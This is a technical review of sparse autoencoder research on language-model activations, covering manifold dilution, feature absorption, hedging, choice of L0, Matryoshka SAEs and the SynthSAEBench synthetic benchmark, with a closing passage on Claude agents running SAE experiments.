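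### From the synthetic benchmark to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions: six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input is the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked the few decoder directions that best explained the manifold's true contribution, switched off all the other latents, and measured how much of that contribution the SAE reproduced.

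The score was best near $k = 4$ and fell on either side. When $k$ was smaller, unrelated manifolds shared latents. As $k$ grew larger, a growing number of redundant latents fired at each point, an effect called dilution. Even then, the researchers could use the Ising couplings to group the latents by manifold and recover the shapes.

The peak at $k = 4$ is probably not capture in the full sense. The eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so four of them together need about ten latents. With $k = 4$, each of the four gets only one latent on average, so a group of latents can't jointly span a plane on every input. The couplings also separated the manifolds most cleanly when $k$ was about 8 to 16. The best score may come from giving each manifold one latent at a time.

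The real-model test used five SAE designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The prompts varied one concept at a time, such as a person's age, the temperature, a colour or the year. As more latents were added to the group for a concept, the explained variance kept rising well past the concept's embedding dimension before it levelled off. Individual latents covered limited, overlapping regions of the concept's manifold. The paper concludes that these SAEs dilute manifolds, meaning that they spread each one over more latents than its embedding dimension.

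In both the toy and the real model, SAEs preserve a manifold's shape but spread it over more latents than it needs, and patterns of joint firing can help to reassemble it. In Llama, the Ising method grouped latents for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which encodes the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

The Llama SAEs mostly had a $k$ of 64, 128 or 256, but we can't tell whether those values are above or below the best one, because nobody knows how many manifolds a typical activation contains. The toy manifolds are also continuous by construction, whereas the weekdays in the same Llama model look like seven separate states. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's output changed smoothly as they moved activations from one day to the next, but Gupta and colleagues saw this only when they intervened close to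 the output. When they intervened at layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between.

It isn't obvious that the SAEs did badly on years, either. Most learned some latents that respond to years with a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues present these as fragments of one curved manifold. But "ends in 7" and "is in the 1980s" are also good concepts, and a model might use them separately.

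### Unstable latents and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain two well-known complaints about SAEs. First, SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents, as Paulo and Belrose found. A circle can be divided into arcs starting from any point, so two SAEs can divide it differently but equally well. Second, adding a single latent's direction to an activation often has a weak or erratic effect on the model's behaviour. On a curved manifold, this addition moves the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

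To support the first claim, they compared SAEs of different designs. The decoder directions matched poorly. The codes matched only slightly better on random text, but matched well on inputs from a single manifold. Their explanation predicts this, but the result is weak evidence for it, because any SAE that reconstructs a manifold accurately has to preserve its shape somewhere in the code. A good match on those inputs would therefore be likely whatever caused the latents to differ.

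Instability also has causes that don't involve manifolds. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained failed on toy features that were all single directions, and Liu's results suggest that some of the disagreement between seeds comes from stopping training too early.

If latents for single-direction concepts differed between seeds as much as latents on manifolds do, that would count against the manifold explanation. So would finding that groups of latents that fire together differ between seeds as much as individual latents do. The explanation also implies that weekday latents should be fairly stable, because seven separate points can't be divided at arbitrary places, and that colour latents should vary more. Steering along a manifold should also work clearly better than adding a single latent's direction with the same strength. The work described here doesn't report any of these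 comparisons.

### Groups of directions as latents

Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE (SASA), whose basic unit is a small subspace spanned by a group of $r$ decoder directions. The encoder computes a vector of $r$ numbers for each group, keeps the $s$ longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Within an active group, the numbers can have either sign and carry no sparsity penalty, so a group with $r = 2$ could represent the whole weekday plane. Another penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

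Their case for this design rests partly on a bound. Suppose a concept has $d$ dimensions and activations of length $t$, and an ordinary SAE may use at most $k < d$ latents on it at once. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the SAE needs at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents for this concept, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a 16-dimensional concept with four latents active, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 8. With one latent active, it multiplies it by 32,768.

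They tested this on toy data with 256 concepts of 1 to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, with four concepts active per input. Each SAE had 4,096 decoder directions, of which 64 or 32 could be active. The table compares the results with those from layer 7 of GPT-2, where each SAE had 24,576 directions, about 120 of them active.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, 64 active | Units per 16-dimensional concept | 31.8 latents | 1.2 groups |
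| Toy, 32 active | Units per 16-dimensional concept | 646.8 latents | 2.1 groups |
| Toy, 32 active | Explained variance, 16-dimensional concepts | 47.1% | 83.0% |
| Toy, 32 active | Explained variance, one-dimensional concepts | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-2 | Absorption, ten concept families | 46.4–55.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-2 | Accuracy in identifying the family member | at most 68.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-2 | Next-token prediction preserved | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
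| GPT-2 | Accuracy of automated explanations | 86.3–88.4% | 83.2% |

The ordinary SAE in the toy test, a TopK SAE, did not fragment concepts of any size when it had 64 active latents. It used about two latents per dimension, which is what one pair of opposite latents per axis would give. With 32 active latents, it broke the largest concepts into hundreds of pieces and reconstructed them badly.

The toy set-up favours SASA, because the researchers let it activate exactly four groups, the true number of concepts per input, but it still reconstructed one-dimensional concepts less well than TopK. The groups also did not reliably show how many dimensions a concept has. In a separate toy test, the extra penalty only reduced the number of dimensions that groups used for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2.

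The concept families tested on GPT-2 included weekdays, months, countries and colours. SASA did much better on absorption, which measures how far other latents stand in for a concept's main latents when those are weak or inactive. The member of the family present could also be predicted more accurately from SASA's groups. This second comparison is less fair than it looks, because Dalili and Mahdavi considered only latents that fire on at least half of a family's examples. That excludes a latent that fires only on Mondays, even though seven such latents, one for each day, would be enough to identify the day perfectly.

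They also steered Mistral 7B with a group that responds to months. Removing the group's subspace from the activation cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding the group's steering vector at double strength raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors raised it to 8.3% at most. This shows that the group affects the model's output, but they did not compare it with single latents from an ordinary SAE. The steering also made months in general more likely instead of shifting the output from one month to another, so the experiment doesn't test whether curvature is why single latents steer poorly.

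A group can also contain more than one concept. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's code. The group could represent a single concept of calendar time or four related concepts that share a subspace. SASA cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

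## Correlation, hierarchy and the choice of sparsity

An SAE can fail to recover concepts that tend to occur together, even when each is a single direction. Researchers have used toy models to isolate three ways this happens: absorption, hedging, and mixing due to a wrong L0. In each case, the correct dictionary has a higher training loss than one that mixes concepts, so more thorough training can't solve the problem. The evidence that the same mechanisms operate in language models is much stronger for absorption than for the other two.

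### Absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so the concept "is the word 'short'" never occurs without the concept "starts with S". These concepts form a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "is the word 'short'" as the child. In absorption, an SAE has a latent for the parent, but this latent does not activate when some of the children occur.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reproduced this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1. When all four fired independently, the SAE learned them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) fired, still on 5% of inputs. The SAE still had a latent with the parent's exact direction, but this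 latent no longer fired when the child was present. The child's latent had learned the sum of both directions.

If the parent has direction $g_1$ and the child $g_2$, the activation for "short" is $g_1 + g_2$. As in the earlier example of a feature that never fires alone, one latent with this merged direction can represent the activation in place of two.

| Input | True dictionary: $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Absorbed dictionary: $g_1$ and $g_1 + g_2$ |
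|---|---|---|
| Another word with S, such as "sun" | 1 latent | 1 latent |
| "short" | 2 latents | 1 latent |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. In the toy, the parent fires alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so absorption lowers the average number of active latents for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues also prove a gradual version. If $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, reconstruction is perfect throughout and the average L1 norm is

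$$p_{\text{parent alone}} + p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta),$$

so a little more absorption always lowers the loss. The proof lets the child's direction become longer than 1. If decoder directions must have length 1, the norm for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, which is still a saving.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. It also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, because a latent left unused on one input can be used to improve the reconstruction of another. Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent fired at only 0.22 if both parent and child had strength 1, and not at all if the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child sometimes fired without the parent.

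According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, researchers first noticed absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and then built the toy model to test their guess about the cause. The toy model therefore explains a known problem rather than predicting a new one, and the question is how well its details match the absorption seen in Gemma Scope.

The language-model test used first letters because a word's first letter is unambiguous. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word, trained linear probes for the 26 letters on the word's activations, and found the SAE latent most similar to each probe. None of the SAEs matched the probes' average F1. In one SAE at layer 3, for example, the main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. Another latent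 fired on "short" in its various spellings. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does.

Two interventions showed that the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

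They then measured an absorption rate in hundreds of SAEs. This is the share of words the probe classifies correctly for which none of the main letter latents fire and one other latent, which points partly along the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

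This is good evidence for the mechanism as well as the symptom, that latents miss some of the words they should detect. In the toy model, the child's decoder direction contains the parent's, and the parent's latent does not fire where the child's does. The "short" latent shows both patterns, and the rate increases with the pressure for sparsity, as the explanation implies.

The activations alone don't determine which dictionary is correct, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Whichever is correct, anyone who relies on the main latent to find words that start with S will miss "short".

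The toy model was a less reliable test of remedies. Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, because the parent's latent must stay inactive on some inputs that contain its decoder direction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tried tied SAEs, which use the same weights for both, and this seemed to solve the problem in the toy. But tied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something similar. *Broken Latents* suggests this is because the original toy had as many latents as features. When the SAE had fewer latents than features, tying failed in the toy as well.

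### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an SAE has too few latents. Their smallest toy model has two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. Ideally, this latent would represent only one feature. If the features are correlated, it usually mixes them, which the researchers call hedging.

Suppose, for example, that 25% of passages mention December. Snow comes up in 20% of those passages and in 10% of the others, so the correlation is weak. Let the latent fire with a fixed value whenever December is present, and only then. The best reconstruction in each case is the average activation, which is (1, 0.2) with December and (0, 0.1) without it. The decoder bias can provide (0, 0.1), so the latent has to provide the difference:

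$$(1,\ 0.2) - (0,\ 0.1) = (1,\ 0.1).$$

The best direction for the December latent therefore has a snow component. Including it lowers the average squared error to 0.1075, from 0.1094 for a pure December direction. The reduction is less than 2%, but no term in the reconstruction loss penalizes the mixing.

In general, the amount of the second feature in the latent is how often that feature occurs when the first is present, minus how often it occurs when the first is absent. The table compares this rule with the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained.

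| Relation between the features | Second feature, when first is present | Second feature, when first is absent | Predicted mixing | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | No mixing |
| Second is a child of the first | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Positive mixing |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Positive mixing if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative mixing |

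In the parent–child case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. The rule gives 0.2, or about 0.24 if the latent can also fire more strongly when both features are present.

A strong L1 penalty kept the SAE from mixing positively correlated features. A December latent that contains some snow also fires slightly when only snow is present, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. It didn't help when the features were negatively correlated or had a parent–child relationship, because mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often in those cases. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly whether their correlation was positive or negative. Hedging in this toy model therefore requires both correlation and too few latents. Wider SAEs should reduce hedging, but they increase absorption.

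To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without them. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that belongs to a concept that now has its own latent. They measured how far the difference between the two versions of each old latent pointed along the new latents, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions. This score was above zero for every SAE they tested on Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much higher for narrow SAEs.

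One example closely matches the toy model. The researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to respond to CSS files, the style sheets of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files.

The overall score is weaker evidence, because random directions are a lenient baseline. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any changes in the old ones probably align with those directions more than random directions do. The score could therefore be positive without hedging. A better comparison would use 64 latents from another SAE for the same model. The trend with width is also hard to interpret, because adding 64 latents expands a 128-latent SAE by half but a 65,536-latent SAE by only 0.1%. A low score for a wide SAE might mean only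 that few of its latents were correlated with any of the 64 new ones. Hedging probably occurs in language models, but the score is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Too few active latents

Similar mixing can occur in an SAE that has a latent for every feature but can't use enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a toy with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features.

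They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the shared feature. The added component had the same sign as the correlation. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. When the L0 was below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

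The example of December and snow again shows why. Suppose 20% of passages mention only December, 20% only snow and 20% both, and the SAE has two latents but can use only one per passage. With the correct dictionary, the SAE must leave out one concept when both are present, which gives a squared error of 1 on those passages and 0.2 on average. If the snow latent changes from (0, 1) to (0.53, 0.85), the error becomes 0.28 on passages with only snow and 0.11 on passages with both. The average error falls to 0.076, even though the dictionary is now wrong because its snow latent includes part of December.

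Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when features are perpendicular and some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce the reconstruction error. Training will therefore move the SAE away from that dictionary.

But the proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It covers SAEs without biases and implies that positive mixing is always favoured in them, even between features that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The trained SAEs behaved differently in both cases, probably because the decoder bias can supply the average contribution of the omitted features, leaving only the correlations for the latents to use.

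A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which would rank the wrong dictionary above the correct one here. Training with an L0 of 5 caused mixing in every latent, while an L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not, so it seems safer to start too high.

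### A diagnostic for the L0

To estimate the right L0 for a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions should be more similar. They therefore averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $L$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{L}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

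In the 50-feature toy, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the true L0 when the space had only 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, but in both models the average rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, individual concepts were also easiest to read from a few latents when the L0 was near 200. They estimated that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAEs, had an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

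The agreement between the diagnostic and the classification benchmark is good evidence that a very low L0 harms SAEs, but it doesn't confirm that the harm comes from mixing correlated concepts. Absorption also gets worse as L0 falls, and it makes decoder directions more similar because children of the same parent all take on the parent's direction. The diagnostic's minimum also need not mark the true L0 in a real model. Prieto and colleagues found that networks can give related words similar directions. When they do, a correct dictionary would also contain similar latents.

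There may be no single correct L0. In *A is for Absorption*, the Gemma Scope latents for first letters had the highest average F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents fire too often and others too rarely. The best L0 also depends on the number of latents. With 25 latents for the 50 toy features, it was about 7.6 instead of 11, and some hedging remained even at that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

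A correct L0 isn't sufficient either, since most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had one and still failed.

### Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy

Researchers first demonstrated on toy hierarchies that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. These SAEs require the first latents, called the inner dictionary, to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent, and parent and child are both present with strength 1. If the parent's latent fires, the inner reconstruction misses only the child and has a squared error of 1. If the parent's latent does not fire because the child's latent has absorbed its direction, the squared error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now makes the inner reconstruction worse.

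Bussmann and colleagues tested an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which a child feature could fire only when its parent did. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only small errors.

They also found this difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names in general still fired on that name.

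On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better at removing one concept without disturbing others, but took about 50% longer to train. The large fall in absorption supports the toy model's explanation, because Matryoshka training changes the part of the loss which, on this explanation, causes absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same combination of better latents and worse reconstruction on their large synthetic benchmark. However, Bussmann and colleagues saw no clear advantage on models trained only on chess or Othello, where the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs at a high L0.

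The disadvantage is more hedging. An inner dictionary is effectively a narrow SAE, so training reduces its error by mixing in some of the concepts it has no separate latents for. For example, a parent concept's latent includes a small component of each child concept's direction.

Absorption has the opposite effect on the parent's encoder, which learns to subtract the child. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues used this to make the two errors cancel, by multiplying the inner dictionary's loss by a weight. A weight of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a weight of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging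 of the most common one.

They then trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries, each weighted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. These did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including how well a single latent could detect a concept. But larger inner weights did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried smaller weights for the inner dictionaries, making each weight proportional to the number of latents that dictionary added. This version reconstructed better but did worse on absorption and spurious correlations, so they kept the weights equal. The two results may be compatible, because weighting by added latents reduces the influence of the smallest dictionaries more than a factor of 0.75 does.

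*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss in Matryoshka training keeps an SAE's early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

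## Synthetic data at realistic scale

The toy models of absorption, hedging and mixing have at most 50 features, and each isolates one difficulty. This makes causes easy to see, but it doesn't show which difficulty matters most when they all occur together. Nearly every paper also uses its own toy model, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to address both problems. It is a fixed source of synthetic activations with 16,384 ground-truth features, and combines superposition, correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequencies. One GPU generates about 300,000 activations per second, so training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes.

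### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The first step decides which features fire. Each feature needs its own frequency $p_i$, and some features should coincide more often than others. The benchmark achieves both with a Gaussian copula. It draws one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations between the numbers, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

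Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. A feature that should fire on 5% of inputs gets a threshold of 1.64, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time. The threshold sets how often each feature fires, so the correlation matrix $\Sigma$ affects only how often features fire together.

A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have 134 million separate entries. The benchmark instead computes a number for each feature from the same 25 random factors, each with a small random weight, plus some noise of the feature's own. With the standard weights, the numbers for two features typically have a weak correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Two features that each fire on 5% of inputs would fire together only about 20% more or less often than by chance.

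In the second step, each firing feature gets a strength drawn from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The mean strength falls from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest.

The third step imposes a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features. They form 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. The rules are:

1. If a parent is inactive, its children become inactive too.
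2. If several children of the same parent fire, one stays active at random and the others become inactive.
3. The surviving child's strength is multiplied by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength.

Suppose "animal" has a mean strength of 5 and fires at 6, and its children "dog" and "bird" both fire. If "dog" is kept and has a strength of 4.5, its final strength is 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4. These rules remove many firings, so the benchmark raises the children's initial frequencies to compensate. If a child should fire on 5% of inputs and its parent fires on 20%, the child's initial frequency is set to 25%, because 25% of 20% is 5%. It is then raised further to make up for the times a sibling is kept instead.

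The last step adds up the directions, each scaled by its strength $c_i$, and a fixed offset $b$:

$$x = \sum_i c_i\, g_i + b$$

In this formula, $g_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, as in earlier sections. The directions start as random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and a short optimisation then pushes them slightly further apart.

In the standard configuration, feature frequencies fall from 40% to 0.05%, roughly as the inverse square root of a feature's rank, and an average of 34 features are active on each input (the L0). The activations have about the same length as those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer latents than the model has concepts. The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 active on an average input.

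### What the SAEs recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the average scores at an L0 of 25.

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
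| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best. Matryoshka's lead depends on the L0. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka reaches an F1 of 0.86 and BatchTopK and JumpReLU both reach 0.82, but BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka. Many of Matryoshka's latents stop firing at low L0. The researchers regard this as a training problem that a better auxiliary loss can reduce. The other designs improve below the true L0 of 25, which the researchers attribute to absorption.

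Supervised linear probes did much better than any of these SAEs, with a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A flat boundary can therefore separate nearly all of these features from the rest. A JumpReLU SAE could in principle use the probes' boundaries as its encoder and score just as well, so the shape of its receptive fields can't explain its lower score. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 but kept the threshold for SAE latents at zero.

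The MCC should be judged against a practical limit below 1. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) reports fitting 4,096 decoder directions to the exact strengths of the true features, as an SAE with a perfect encoder would, and getting an MCC of only about 0.87. The shortfall looks like hedging, because the other 12,288 features have no latents of their own. Matryoshka's MCC of 0.79 is about 0.08 below this practical limit.

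Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that earlier work had found in SAEs for language models and that also appear on the benchmark:

- Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct activations relatively badly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but detect concepts badly.
- SAE latents are less accurate detectors than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 increases recall and reduces precision.
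- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs trained on language models, reported the Matryoshka pattern. The agreement is encouraging, but some of these patterns would appear on almost any data. For example, a detector that fires more often nearly always gains recall and loses precision. The researchers also knew all five patterns when they designed the synthetic benchmark, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting a new one. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are the most informative, because these designs rank very differently on other synthetic data.

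The ranking of SAE designs stayed fairly stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied SynthSAEBench's correlations, frequencies and spread of strengths, and when they tried a deeper hierarchy. Stronger correlations slightly increased explained variance for most designs and slightly reduced F1, as expected if SAEs mix correlated features. The main exception to the usual ranking was that the plain L1 design had the best MCC when strengths varied widely, which the researchers could not explain.

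### How Matching Pursuit overfits

Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance and had the lowest F1. To test whether superposition caused this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. More overlap reduced explained variance for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it increased explained variance while reducing MCC and F1.

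An earlier calculation showed that Matching Pursuit, a step-by-step search, can explain much of an activation with random, wrong directions. This is easier in fewer dimensions, where random directions align more closely with the activation by chance. The best-fitting of 4,096 random directions removes less than 1% of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256. Over 25 steps, the total is at most about 20% in 1,536 dimensions and 70% in 256.

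Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may explain why more powerful encoders have struggled to beat the simple linear encoder of an ordinary SAE. A one-pass encoder computes every pre-activation from the original activation, so it can't repeatedly select directions that happen to fit the remainder. Its limited power may protect against overfitting.

### The lower-bound argument

SynthSAEBench is meant to provide a lower bound on how difficult real activations are. The argument has two premises:

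1. The synthetic activations satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, because each one is a sparse sum of fixed directions.
2. Real activations are no easier to decompose.

If both are true, an SAE design that fails on the benchmark will also fail on a language model.

The first premise is true by construction, but the sparse-coding account of SAEs also assumes that the dictionary has room for every direction, and here there are four features for each latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this shortage part of the problem that SAEs have to solve. However, it weakens their further conclusion that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. The MCC limit of 0.87 shows that some of the shortfall comes from having too few latents. More importantly, the benchmark shows that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true. It can't show that the hypothesis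 is true of real models, or that departures from it cause none of the SAE failures on them.

The second premise is harder to assess, because nobody knows which settings would match a real model. The researchers set the amount of superposition by measuring how much each direction overlaps with its nearest neighbour. This overlap averages about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to what a billion features would produce in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The figure of a billion is a guess, but a different number would change the estimate little, because the overlap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

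The number of features active at the same time matters more. If $k$ features with random directions are active in $n$ dimensions, their overlaps disturb the dot product for any one feature by roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ times a typical strength. On the benchmark this is

$$\sqrt{34/768} \approx 0.21.$$

Gemma-2-2B would have the same interference if about 100 concepts were active. If only 34 were active, its interference would be 0.12, and the benchmark would be harder than the real model in this respect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommended an L0 of 200 to 250 for layer 12. With that many concepts active, the interference would be about 0.3, and the real model would be harder than the benchmark.

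This comparison assumes that real directions are random too, which they probably aren't. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues learned directions that depended on which features fire together, and this reduced harmful interference. A language model that did the same would have less harmful interference than the formula suggests. But an SAE may separate related concepts less reliably when their directions are similar.

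Other simplifications probably make the benchmark easier than real activations. Its concepts are less strongly correlated than "Christmas" and "December". Its hierarchy gives each child only one parent, whereas a real concept may belong to several categories. It has no concepts represented as circles or other curved shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also mention "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model. These would usually make decomposition harder, though nobody can be sure.

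The second premise is plausible but unproven. A failure on SynthSAEBench is a good reason to doubt a design, especially if it persists when the settings change. But the design could still work on real activations if their directions are better arranged than random ones.

A good score is much weaker evidence, because the argument applies only to designs that fail. Chanin soon ran into this problem. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how he had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments on SynthSAEBench in a loop, with occasional suggestions from him. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, equal to the supervised probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with a high L0 and lower it gradually, which had also worked in the 50-feature toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*. Another was an encoder that refines its first estimate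 of the code in a few more steps. Using more than three steps increased explained variance but made recovery worse, much as with Matching Pursuit.

Bussmann had run a similar experiment, in which Claude agents found a different method that reached an F1 of 0.989. After the encoder chooses its latents, this method checks whether removing each one would harm the reconstruction and drops those that contribute too little. Its score is higher than the linear probes', so the probes' score is not the upper limit on this benchmark.

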